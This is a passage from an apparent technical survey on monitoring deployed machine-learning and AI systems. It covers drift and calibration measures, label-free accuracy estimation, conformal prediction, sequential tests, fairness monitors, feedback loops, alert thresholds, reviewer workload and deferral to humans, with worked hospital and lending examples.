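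Suppose instead that the mix stays at 50/50 but accuracy in the second group falls to 55%, perhaps because a new guideline has changed the right answers there. Overall accuracy falls to 75%, but the index is 0. Drift in the inputs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. An operator who relies on the index alone would investigate the first case and miss the second.

The two cases are examples of two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the probability of each right answer for a given input stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) adds that input changes often have very little effect on performance, and that nobody can convert drift measures into lost accuracy. At best, an operator can use them as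 a sign to look more closely.

### Calibration error and accuracy estimated from confidence

Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, its confidence matches how often it is right, so its average confidence over a month's cases estimates that month's accuracy. *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) shows that under perfect calibration this estimate is right on average and converges on the true accuracy as cases accumulate.

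Confidence can also be used to estimate how many errors of each kind a model makes. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes the calculation. Suppose the head-scan tool assigns five scans bleeding probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and flags those above 0.5. The two flagged scans contain an expected 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 bleeds and 0.3 false alarms. The three unflagged scans contain an expected 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 missed bleeds and 2.5 healthy patients. Expected accuracy is (1.7 + 2.5)/5, or 84%. Over thousands of scans, a hospital could track the expected number of missed bleeds without labels, provided the probabilities are right.

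Calibration error measures how wrong they are. An analyst groups cases with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of cases:

Calibration error = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

This formula needs labels. A developer can compute the error and correct the probabilities before release, but afterwards has to assume that the correction still holds. For language models, the uncorrected probabilities can be far off. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) reports calibration errors from 0.14 to 0.55 on four benchmarks of computer-using agents when the confidence in each step came from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. At 0.55, confidence and success rate differ by about 55 percentage points on average, so the average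 confidence would be useless as an estimate of accuracy.

A low calibration error can also be misleading because it is an average. In the two-group example, a model that reports 85% confidence on every case has a calibration error of zero at release, even though it is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second. When the mix moves to 60/40, accuracy rises to 87% but the model's average confidence stays at 85%. If it instead reported 95% in the first group and 75% in the second, its average confidence would also rise to 87%.

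Białek and colleagues developed a method, PAPE, that recalibrates a model for the inputs it currently receives. It has four steps:

1. Mix labelled cases from before the change with new, unlabelled ones, and train a second model to tell old from new.
2. Use the second model's output to weight each old case by how much more common such cases have become. In the two-group example, the weights are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the first group and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the second.
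3. Recalibrate the original model's confidence on the weighted old cases, whose labels are known.
4. Apply the recalibrated confidence to the new cases and estimate accuracy from it.

Białek and colleagues prove that for accuracy, and for other measures that average a score over single cases, the expected estimate is off by no more than the calibration error on the new data. But nobody can compute that error without new labels, and the method keeps it low only under covariate shift. Here is what the different signals would show in the two-group example, for a model whose confidence matches its accuracy in each group at release:

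| | At release | Mix moves to 60/40 | Second group falls to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 87% | 75% |
| Population stability index | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average confidence | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| Estimate from reweighted old cases | 85% | 87% | 85% |

In the last column, the calibration error is now 0.5 × |55% − 75%|, or 10 percentage points, and the estimates are wrong by exactly that much. The inputs and confidence scores are the same as at release, so no method could detect the loss from them.

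### Why accuracy cannot be estimated without assumptions

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data is in general as hard as solving the prediction problem itself. Suppose an analyst knows everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new inputs. If the method has to work for any classifier, the analyst can determine accuracy on the new data only if these facts, together with some assumption about the shift, leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their right answers. Knowing that relation would also let the analyst work out the best possible classifier. As a corollary, no single method works for every kind of shift.

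Either of two common assumptions makes the estimate possible. Under covariate shift, the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, and reweighting the old data works as long as it included the kinds of inputs now arriving. Under label shift, the frequency of each right answer changes, but cases with a given answer look the same as before. For example, an influx of trauma patients might bring more bleeds that look like earlier ones. The analyst can then work out the new share of bleeds from how often the model flags scans.

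Garg and colleagues show that these two assumptions can give different error rates for the same data. The head-scan tool can illustrate this. It usually flags 12 scans in 100, and one week it flags 25. Suppose tests before release showed that 10% of scans had a bleed, that the tool flagged 75% of those, and that it also flagged 5% of the healthy ones. For simplicity, treat the flag as the only information about each scan. The week's figures per 1,000 scans would then be:

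| | Bleeds flagged | False flags | Bleeds missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 75 | 45 | 25 | 93.0% |
| Now, under label shift | 214 | 36 | 71 | 89.3% |
| Now, under covariate shift | 156 | 94 | 21 | 88.5% |

The number of missed bleeds has almost tripled if the change is label shift, but if it is covariate shift, the number has fallen slightly and the problem is false flags. The safety team would respond very differently to each, but the tool's flags are the same in both cases. A faulty scanner that makes healthy heads look suspicious would also fit the data, and neither assumption covers that possibility.

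Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. The analyst uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model errs on 15% of test cases, the analyst chooses a threshold that 15% of them fall below. If 22% of cases fall below the same threshold after release, the estimated accuracy is 78%. Garg and colleagues say that the method must fail under some shifts, and benchmark tests are needed to show how close its estimates come in practice.

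Later work has looked for weaker assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few input features may change together while everything else keeps its old relation to them. Label shift is a special case. Sparse joint shift is more realistic than assuming that only one thing changed, but it still requires assuming that only a few features are involved. The statistical result can't justify that assumption, though knowledge of the setting sometimes can, for example if the hospital knows that a nearby trauma centre has closed and that its own scanners and guidelines are unchanged.

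The other option is to obtain some labels. If experts check 400 randomly chosen outputs and find 85% of them right, the true accuracy is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of that, whatever kind of drift has occurred. The outputs have to be chosen at random because checking only flagged scans would never reveal a bleed that the system missed.

### Conformal prediction

The methods above estimate an error rate across many cases, but a reviewer deciding which output to check needs information about each output. Conformal prediction provides this by replacing a single answer with a set of plausible answers.

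*Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses it as a runtime monitor. The developer sets aside labelled cases that the model was not trained on and gives each a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the right answer fits the model's output. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. For a new input, the monitor computes the score of every possible answer and compares it with the stored scores:

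p-value of an answer = share of stored scores that are at least as high as its own

The set contains every answer whose p-value is at least a chosen level ε. Suppose there are 200 stored scores, ε is 0.1, and the head-scan tool gives a new scan a 30% probability of bleeding. The answer "bleeding" has a score of 0.7. If 30 of the stored scores are at least that high, its p-value is 0.15. "No bleeding" has a score of 0.3 and, if 90 stored scores are at least that high, a p-value of 0.45. Both p-values are above 0.1, so the set contains both answers, and the monitor raises an alarm because the tool's output does not rule out either answer at this level. An empty set also raises an alarm, since the scan may be unlike anything in the stored data.

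The set then contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. The proof requires adding the new case to the count, but this hardly matters with hundreds of stored scores. The guarantee doesn't require calibration and holds even for a poor model, though the model's sets will be larger. The new cases must be exchangeable with the stored ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, as if they had been shuffled together. Drift breaks this condition. If accuracy in the second group of the earlier example falls without any visible change in the inputs, the sets will contain the right answer less often than guaranteed, but their sizes will not change.

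The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so 90% coverage overall can mean 98% for one half of the patients and 82% for the other. Statisticians have known since the early 2010s that nobody can give a useful guarantee for each individual input without assumptions about the data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends this kind of result to deployment. If inputs and labels may both shift, no label-free method can guarantee coverage for every class (for instance, separately for patients with and without a bleed) and keep the sets small enough to be useful, unless something restricts how the new inputs relate to the right answers. Nobody can tell from the old data and the new inputs alone how far reality departs from such a restriction.

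### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Monitoring involves repeated testing, which makes a false alarm more likely than in a single evaluation. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be run once. If a team runs it every day on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%, even if nothing changes. In simulations, *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that repeated testing without correction produced far too many false alarms, while schemes that corrected for the repetition stayed close to the intended 5%.

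One long-established remedy is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which comes from factory quality control. Let x be 1 if the latest output was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let c be the lowest acceptable accuracy. After each checked case, the monitor updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + c − x)

With c at 80% and true accuracy at 85%, the total tends to fall by 0.05 per case, so it stays near zero. If accuracy drops to 75%, it tends to rise by 0.05 per case and reaches an alarm limit of 10 after roughly 200 cases. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long run of good results before the change does not delay the alarm. The team sets the limit to keep false alarms acceptably rare over a planned period. (How many of the resulting alerts are genuine depends also on how common failures are.)

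A confidence sequence gives an operator an estimate rather than an alarm. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses one to track how well a model of a system matches the system's behaviour. It consists of a lower and an upper bound, L and U, for every time t, such that:

Probability that L ≤ true value ≤ U at every time t ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one time chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence at δ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that all the intervals, including future ones, contain the true value. The operator can therefore check the intervals at any time and stop as soon as the bounds exclude an acceptable value.

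A simple version shows where the guarantee comes from. Divide the permitted error δ among all times, giving time t the portion δ/(t(t+1)). These portions add up to exactly δ over an infinite future. For independent outcomes between 0 and 1 with a constant average, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, then gives a margin of

√( ln(2t(t+1)/δ) / 2t )

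on either side of the observed average. After 1,000 cases with δ = 0.05, the margin is 9.4 percentage points. The same inequality applied to a single look would give 4.3, so freedom to look at any time roughly doubles the uncertainty here. More refined methods, including those in *Alignment Monitoring*, narrow the difference.

Neither tool creates labels. Operators can apply them to labels that arrive late, to a random sample that experts check, or to quantities that need no labels, such as the share of flagged scans. A confidence sequence for the average since release can also be slow to reflect a change. After 10,000 cases at 85% accuracy, 1,000 cases at 75% lower the overall average only to 84.1%. The interval around that average can be valid without showing how the system performed this week. A CUSUM chart or an average over recent cases is better suited to that.

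### Fairness

No single scan can show that the head-scan tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients. Similarly, suppose a bank's model approves 60% of loan applicants from group A and 45% from group B. Each refusal may have a plausible reason on its own, and a reviewer can see the disparity only by comparing the two rates.

One common metric is demographic parity, the difference between the groups' approval rates:

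Probability of approval in group A − probability of approval in group B

The difference in approval rates between the groups here is 15 percentage points, and zero would mean equal rates. The metric needs only decisions and group membership, so it is convenient when labels are missing. But because it doesn't use repayment outcomes, it doesn't show whether the bank refuses people who would have repaid. Equal opportunity comes closer to measuring this by comparing approval rates among applicants who would repay, but it requires labels that the bank lacks for refused applicants.

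*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update such a metric after every decision and output an interval for the true disparity, along with a probability. A monitor is pointwise sound if, at any given moment, the interval contains the true value with at least that probability. It is uniformly sound if, with at least that probability, the intervals contain the true value at every moment. An operator who watches continuously needs uniform soundness, which requires wider intervals, as with confidence sequences. Both guarantees hold for any finite number of decisions, whereas the chi-square approximation for drift becomes reliable only as the samples grow. In the paper's tests, an update took less than a millisecond.

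The monitors don't need access to the bank's model, but they assume that the sequence of applicants and decisions follows a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. They also assume that these probabilities stay constant. If part of the state is hidden from the monitor, such as the applicant's credit score, the method also assumes that the system has run long enough to settle into a steady pattern, and it needs a known limit on how long settling takes. A bank that retrains its model every month would violate the assumption of constant probabilities, so it would have to restart the monitor after each update.

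Small groups limit how quickly a monitor can detect a gap. With the simple confidence sequence from above, splitting the 5% error between the two groups, a gap of 15 points would not be distinguishable from zero after 1,000 applicants from each, because the combined margin is 19 points. After 2,000 from each, the margin is 14 points, just small enough to detect the gap. If group B made up 5% of applicants, the bank would need about 40,000 applications to reach 2,000 from that group. The refined bounds that Henzinger and colleagues use need fewer, but the bank would still have to wait with any method.

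Another obstacle is that most monitoring tools were not designed for fairness in high-stakes decisions. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) extends RTLola, an existing language for describing monitors, with operators for conditional probabilities, so that an analyst can write "the probability of approval, given group A" directly. Naveed and colleagues find that monitoring of fairness and other aspects of responsible use is less mature than monitoring of drift and performance.

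All these methods require data on which group each person belongs to. Henzinger and colleagues' lending monitor can work without the credit score but still needs the group. Many organisations do not collect data on ethnicity, religion or disability, have it only for people who chose to answer, or may face legal limits on using it. An organisation can guess the group from a name or address, but wrong guesses distort the comparison. If the two groups are equally large and 20% of each is misclassified as the other, independently of the decision, a true gap of 15 percentage points appears as 9. If the guess is wrong more often for people whom the bank refuses, the measured gap can be too large or too small. A confidence interval calculated from guessed groups does not account for these errors, so it can be narrow and mathematically valid for the recorded data but still miss the true gap.

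### When people act on the prediction

Everything so far treats the right answer as fixed but unknown. In many uses, people act on a prediction and change the outcome that would have tested it, an effect researchers call performativity.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians see the predicted risk and can schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. Suppose the model marks 100 patients as high-risk, and 50 of them would return if nobody intervened. The clinicians schedule follow-ups for all 100, which prevents 20 returns, so the hospital records only 30. The model's positive predictive value (the share of its positive predictions that come true)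 appears to have fallen from 50% to 30% because the clinicians used its predictions to prevent returns.

The negative predictive value, the share of "will not return" predictions that come true, tends to err in the opposite direction. Clinicians select lower-risk patients for discharge without follow-up, so predictions that these patients will stay out of hospital look more accurate than they would for patients in general. This can hide a real decline in accuracy and lengthen the detection delay. The labels in this example arrive within 30 days, but they don't measure how accurate the predictions would be for patients in general.

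Feng and colleagues restate the question in causal terms. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with follow-up and one without, and the hospital observes only one. The model's standalone performance is how well it predicts the outcome under a given treatment for all patients, including those who received the other treatment. In their causal diagram, the model's output affects the treatment decision, and the treatment affects the outcome. So the records reflect the effect of the treatment and the clinicians' choices as well as the model's accuracy.

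They propose three ways to recover the standalone performance.

The hospital can **randomise the treatment**, assigning follow-ups with known probabilities and weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received. If high-risk patients have a 20% chance of no follow-up, about 20 of the 100 go without. About 10 of those return, and each counts five times, which gives the correct estimate of 50%. The estimate is noisy because it depends on 20 patients, and the hospital must withhold follow-up from some people it believes are at high risk. Feng and colleagues treat randomisation as one design option, but many hospitals would probably find it hard to justify.

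When clinicians decide freely, analysts can **estimate the treatment probabilities** by using a preliminary period to learn how likely each kind of patient is to receive follow-up, then weight in the same way. This requires two assumptions. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment, and conditional exchangeability means that the recorded information covers everything that affects both the clinicians' choice and the outcome. If a clinician schedules a follow-up because a patient seems confused and nobody records the confusion, the estimate is biased, and analysts cannot detect the bias from the data. A more accurate model also makes positivity more likely to fail, because clinicians who trust it may treat every high-risk patient.

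Analysts can instead monitor overconfidence by checking, for several groups of patients, whether predicted risks are more extreme than the actual return rates under the treatment each patient received. For example, the model is overconfident if it predicts a 70% risk of return with follow-up for a group, but only 50% of those who have follow-up return. This method requires no weights and no positivity assumption, although without randomisation it still depends on conditional exchangeability. The result is harder to interpret than a predictive value, because an alarm may come from a very small group or mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

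Feng and colleagues compared these options in twelve simulated scenarios, using CUSUM charts with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The uncorrected method detected a change in the whole population fastest, but only because the predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the model, and it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Among the corrected methods, the overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to detect a decline. Randomising helped only if the change affected the treatment that clinicians rarely chose. For this case, Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence check without randomisation a reasonable choice, which would spare the hospital the experiment and the preliminary period. The simulations show which option works best if clinicians' reasons are fully recorded, because they were designed to meet the method's assumptions.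 They don't test whether a hospital's records are good enough.

The same difficulty arises outside medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on performativity, describes a method called CB-PDD that tries to determine whether a change in the data came from the model's own influence or from outside. The synthesis also notes that causal monitoring works only where the model's effect is identifiable, meaning that the available data and assumptions uniquely determine it. The bank in the earlier example cannot observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If it never lends to anyone like them, no weighting can recover that outcome, so it would have to approve a few such loans at random and accept some losses to find out.

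## Theory: alert thresholds and reviewers' time

Most monitors compute a score for each output, and the alert threshold determines how many outputs people have to check. Lowering the threshold catches more errors, but reviewers also spend more time on false alarms.

### Alert precision

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Reviewers instead notice alert precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong.

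Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day and 1% of them are wrong. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and 495 of the 9,900 right ones. Only 15% of these 585 alerts flag actual errors. Reviewing them all at three minutes each takes about 29 hours a day, which requires about five full-time reviewers if each can spend six hours a day on it.

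Precision is low because right outputs are so much more common than wrong ones. For an error rate e, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f:

precision = e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × f)

The same monitor would have a precision of 67% if 10% of outputs were wrong, and 1.8% if 0.1% were wrong. On a benchmark where half the outputs are wrong, its precision would be 95%, so a team that expects the same in daily use will hire far too few reviewers. The formula also means that as developers improve the AI system, each alert becomes less likely to flag a real error.

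Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% at the same sensitivity would leave about 140 alerts, 65% of them real. That takes a better monitor. A stricter threshold on the existing one also reduces sensitivity, perhaps to 60%:

| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Precision | Review hours | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 29 | 63 |
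| Stricter threshold, same monitor | 60% | 0.5% | 110 | 55% | 5.5 | 42 |
| Better monitor | 90% | 0.5% | 140 | 65% | 7 | 63 |

The last column assumes that reviewers recognise 70% of the errors shown to them. At the original threshold, they correct 63 of the 100 errors. Of the other 37, the monitor missed 10 and the reviewers missed 27, so better reviewing would help more than better detection. A monitor that caught every error would raise the number corrected to 70, while keeping the existing monitor with reviewers who recognised 80% of errors would raise it to 72.

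Reviewers can also make correct outputs wrong. If they wrongly change 5% of the 495 correct outputs that the monitor flags by mistake each day, they introduce about 25 new errors. With the better monitor, they would introduce two or three.

A team could instead add a second monitor to catch errors that the first one misses. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the value of a second check depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first, which is probably often if both read the same inputs. If the second monitor also has 90% sensitivity and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, it misses only one of the 10 errors that the first missed. If it misses eight of the 10, the team catches two more errors a day but may also get almost 500 more false alerts.

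### Auditing the outputs that nobody flagged

The team can estimate precision from reviewers' records, but to estimate sensitivity it also has to check a random sample of unflagged outputs. In the example, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged outputs are errors, so an auditor finds about one error per 940 checks. At three minutes a check, finding each one takes about 47 hours, and a team that audits 30 outputs a day will find about one a month.

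An audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that the monitor misses few of them. If the team spends 15 hours checking 300 unflagged outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged outputs are wrong. That still allows for up to 94 missed errors a day. Even if the team knew that exactly 90 of its alerts were real, the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere between 49% and 100%.

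Auditors' mistakes make this worse. If they recognise 70% of errors, they need about 1,350 checks to find one error. If they also mark 1% of correct outputs as wrong, they will report about 94 false errors for every seven real ones they find. A second person would have to confirm each finding before anyone used it to estimate sensitivity.

The team can save time by sampling more heavily just below the alert threshold. If five of the 10 missed errors are among the 500 unflagged outputs with the highest scores, auditors would find one error per 100 checks there. To estimate the total, they would weight each checked output by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the hospital example with randomised follow-up. They would still have to sample the other 8,915 outputs, even though errors are rarer there, because a monitor may give a low score to the kind of error it cannot detect.

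### Selective prediction

Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer some cases and abstain on the rest, which deployed applications often hand to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for balancing errors against rejections. The share of cases the system answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. Lower coverage usually brings lower risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as finding the threshold that meets a risk limit while letting the system answer as many cases as possible.

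The curve of risk against coverage can be steep. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a language model got 7.31% of 1,218 test prompts wrong. The error rate was 2.56% among the 80% of answers in which it was most confident, and zero among the top 35%. A person who reviewed the 20% in which it was least confident, or 243 answers, would see 64 of the 89 errors. As an alert threshold, this cutoff has a sensitivity of 72% and a precision of 26%.

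*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula for choosing a point on such a curve. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention counts as zero. The average score per case is then:

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − τ)

At τ = 0.5, an error costs as much as a right answer earns. At 0.9 it costs nine times as much, and at 0.99 it costs 99 times as much. For the three measured points, the formula gives:

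| Share answered | Error rate | Utility at τ = 0.5 | At τ = 0.9 | At τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.31% | 0.427 | 0.027 | −0.063 |
| 80% | 2.56% | 0.380 | 0.060 | −0.013 |
| 35% | 0% | 0.175 | 0.035 | 0.004 |

The system should answer all cases if errors are minor, 80% if they are fairly serious, and 35% if they are very serious. The last result is fragile, because finding no errors in 427 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.7%.

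### Choosing a threshold by cost

A team that pays reviewers also has to count their time. Reviewing an output is worthwhile if:

chance that it is wrong × chance that the reviewer corrects it × cost of an uncorrected error > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs €2, an uncorrected error costs €100, and reviewers recognise 70% of errors. An output is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above 2.9%. With perfect reviewers the threshold would be 2%, so less reliable reviewers should receive fewer cases.

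The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities. If the monitor's scores only rank outputs from more to less suspicious, the team can compare thresholds on labelled data instead. In the first table, moving from the stricter threshold to the original one adds about 475 alerts, which contain 30 errors. Reviewers correct 21 of these errors, at about €45 each. The 42 corrections made at the stricter threshold cost about €5 each. If an uncorrected error costs €30, the team should therefore keep the stricter threshold. The average over all 585 alerts is about €19 per correction, which misleadingly makes the original threshold look worthwhile.

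### Learning to defer

Selective prediction is based only on how likely the model is to be wrong, while learning to defer also takes into account whether a person would do better. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) trains a classifier together with a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the human makes the prediction in each case. Suppose the head-scan tool has a 60% chance of being right about a badly blurred scan and the radiologist has a 62% chance. For a scan with traces of earlier surgery, the figures are 80% and 97%. A rule based on the tool's confidence would send the radiologist the blurred scan first, but the radiologist's time is much better spent on the other one.

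To learn such a rule, developers need records of how well people do on each kind of case, and the learned rule may work no better than deferring based on the model's confidence. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* compared the two approaches, using a larger language model in place of the human, and found no detectable difference in accuracy. In one configuration, passing 10% of prompts to the larger model lowered overall accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. Deferral can lower accuracy if the helper is worse than the original model on the deferred cases.

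Deferral can save reviewers a lot of time when the model's errors are concentrated in a few cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes an image classifier that was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and only 57.7% of those it deferred. With 1% deferred, people would review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000. The paper estimates that this would take at most three hours instead of 302. But the 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds per image, and the paper also estimates that easy images take one second. If nearly all the images are easy, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, so deferral would save about 90% of the time rather than 99%.

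### READY

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply these ideas to AI agents that audit patient records. An agent might have to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, gives one of four verdicts (yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate"), and states its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

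reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases. For each system, they used half the cases to find the threshold that required the least review, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. A system qualified if its reliability on the second half was at least 76%, after allowing for sampling error in the accepted cases.

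Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to reviewers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Across all 16 systems, how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

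Both percentages are higher than 76% reliability requires, because Chatrath and colleagues guarded against choosing a threshold that worked only by luck. They required an estimate of at least 81% on the first half of the cases. The final estimates on the second half were 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5, well above the 76% target. By the same formula, if reviewers received randomly chosen cases, they would need to review about 48% of them to reach 81% with either system. Compared with this baseline, GPT-5.4's confidence scores saved reviewers a modest amount of work and Sonnet 5's saved considerably more.

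The biggest weakness is that no reviewers took part. The researchers assumed that people resolve 90% of the cases they receive, and repeated the analysis with other values:

| Assumed success of reviewers | Review needed with GPT-5.4 | Review needed with Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

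The difference between the systems grows from almost nothing with perfect reviewers to 27 percentage points with weaker ones, because each reviewed case adds less reliability and the system has to send many more cases for review. If reviewers are assumed to succeed in 90% of cases and the accepted cases are less accurate than that, no threshold can bring reliability above 90%.

A comparison at a single target can also depend on which confidence values a system happens to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values and met the requirement only when every case was reviewed. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked its verdicts better, yet it needed 61.9% of its cases reviewed, against 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets, and the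 same caution applies to their main pair. The pair's advantage also depends on what counts as success. When a correct verdict with a serious flaw in the investigation counted as a failure, neither system could qualify without sending every case to a reviewer.

### When alerts exceed reviewers' time

READY assumes that reviewers succeed equally often however many cases they receive. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises most work on deferral for this assumption. Its method, FALCON, models a reviewer whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so each case sent affects how well the reviewer handles later ones. It may therefore be better not to send a tired reviewer a moderately doubtful case, which saves their attention for a harder one.

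Suppose the team in the running example has three reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on alerts. At three minutes each, they can handle 360 of the 585. If they take alerts in random order and the rest lapse, they see about 55 of the 90 real errors and correct 39. They could instead hurry through all 585 in under two minutes each, but this would be better only if they still recognised more than 43% of errors at that speed. The better monitor's 140 alerts would fit easily into their day. (Practitioners' reports of alert fatigue come from the surveys.)

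Delays start before reviewers reach full capacity, because alerts arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, alerts arrive at random and review times vary around an average of three minutes. An alert then waits 12 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 57 minutes if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. This wait adds to the detection delay.

The best threshold therefore changes with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to defer to experts while it is running, where the penalty for deferring depends on how busy the experts are. The system gets feedback only on the cases it sends to people, and gets it late, so it has no direct evidence about the answers it releases without review, just as the bank has none about the applicants it refuses.

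If reviewers can't read every alert, someone has to decide which come first. The obvious order is by the chance of an error, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers' time may be better spent on errors they can fix. They propose ranking outputs by:

chance of an error × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained planted errors, and 20% of all answers could be reviewed. Both rankings selected almost as many wrong answers as this limit allowed, which left about 60% of the errors unreviewed. But the proposed ranking selected about 102 errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with 43 when ranking by risk alone. After correction, 72% of the errors remained with the proposed ranking, compared with 88%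 when ranking by risk alone.

This result depends on what counts as a successful review. Park and colleagues gave credit only for corrections that a fixed rule could make from the evidence, and no people reviewed the answers. The proposed ranking found nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, and it left more of the severe errors unreviewed than the ranking by risk did. A reviewer who can't correct an answer can often still withhold it or ask an expert, as with a doubtful head scan. In such cases, putting easy corrections first could leave the most dangerous errors in use.

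## Benchmark tests of monitors

A team can get a monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from a benchmark test, in which researchers run the monitor on cases with known answers.

### The ensembled monitoring model

A hospital that buys a head-scan tool usually gets a black box. The vendor keeps the model's internal values and training data secret, and some products return only a yes or a no, so the hospital has no probabilities to calibrate. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested a monitor that works anyway. Their ensembled monitoring model (EMM) consists of five other neural networks that look for bleeding in the same scan. The monitor counts how many of the five give the same answer as the product and turns the count into a confidence level with advice for the radiologist:

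| Confidence in the product | If its answer is "bleed" | If its answer is "no bleed" | Advice to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | All 5 agree | All 5 agree | Rely on the answer more than usual |
| Similar | 3 or 4 agree | 1 to 4 agree | Treat the answer as usual |
| Decreased | 0 to 2 agree | None agree | Set the answer aside and read the scan in the conventional way |

The rule is much stricter for "no bleed" answers. If the product finds no bleed and four of the five networks find one, the radiologist still sees "similar confidence". Fang and colleagues chose these thresholds with advice from radiologists, after checking the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. When they tried a looser rule for "no bleed" answers, unnecessary reviews increased.

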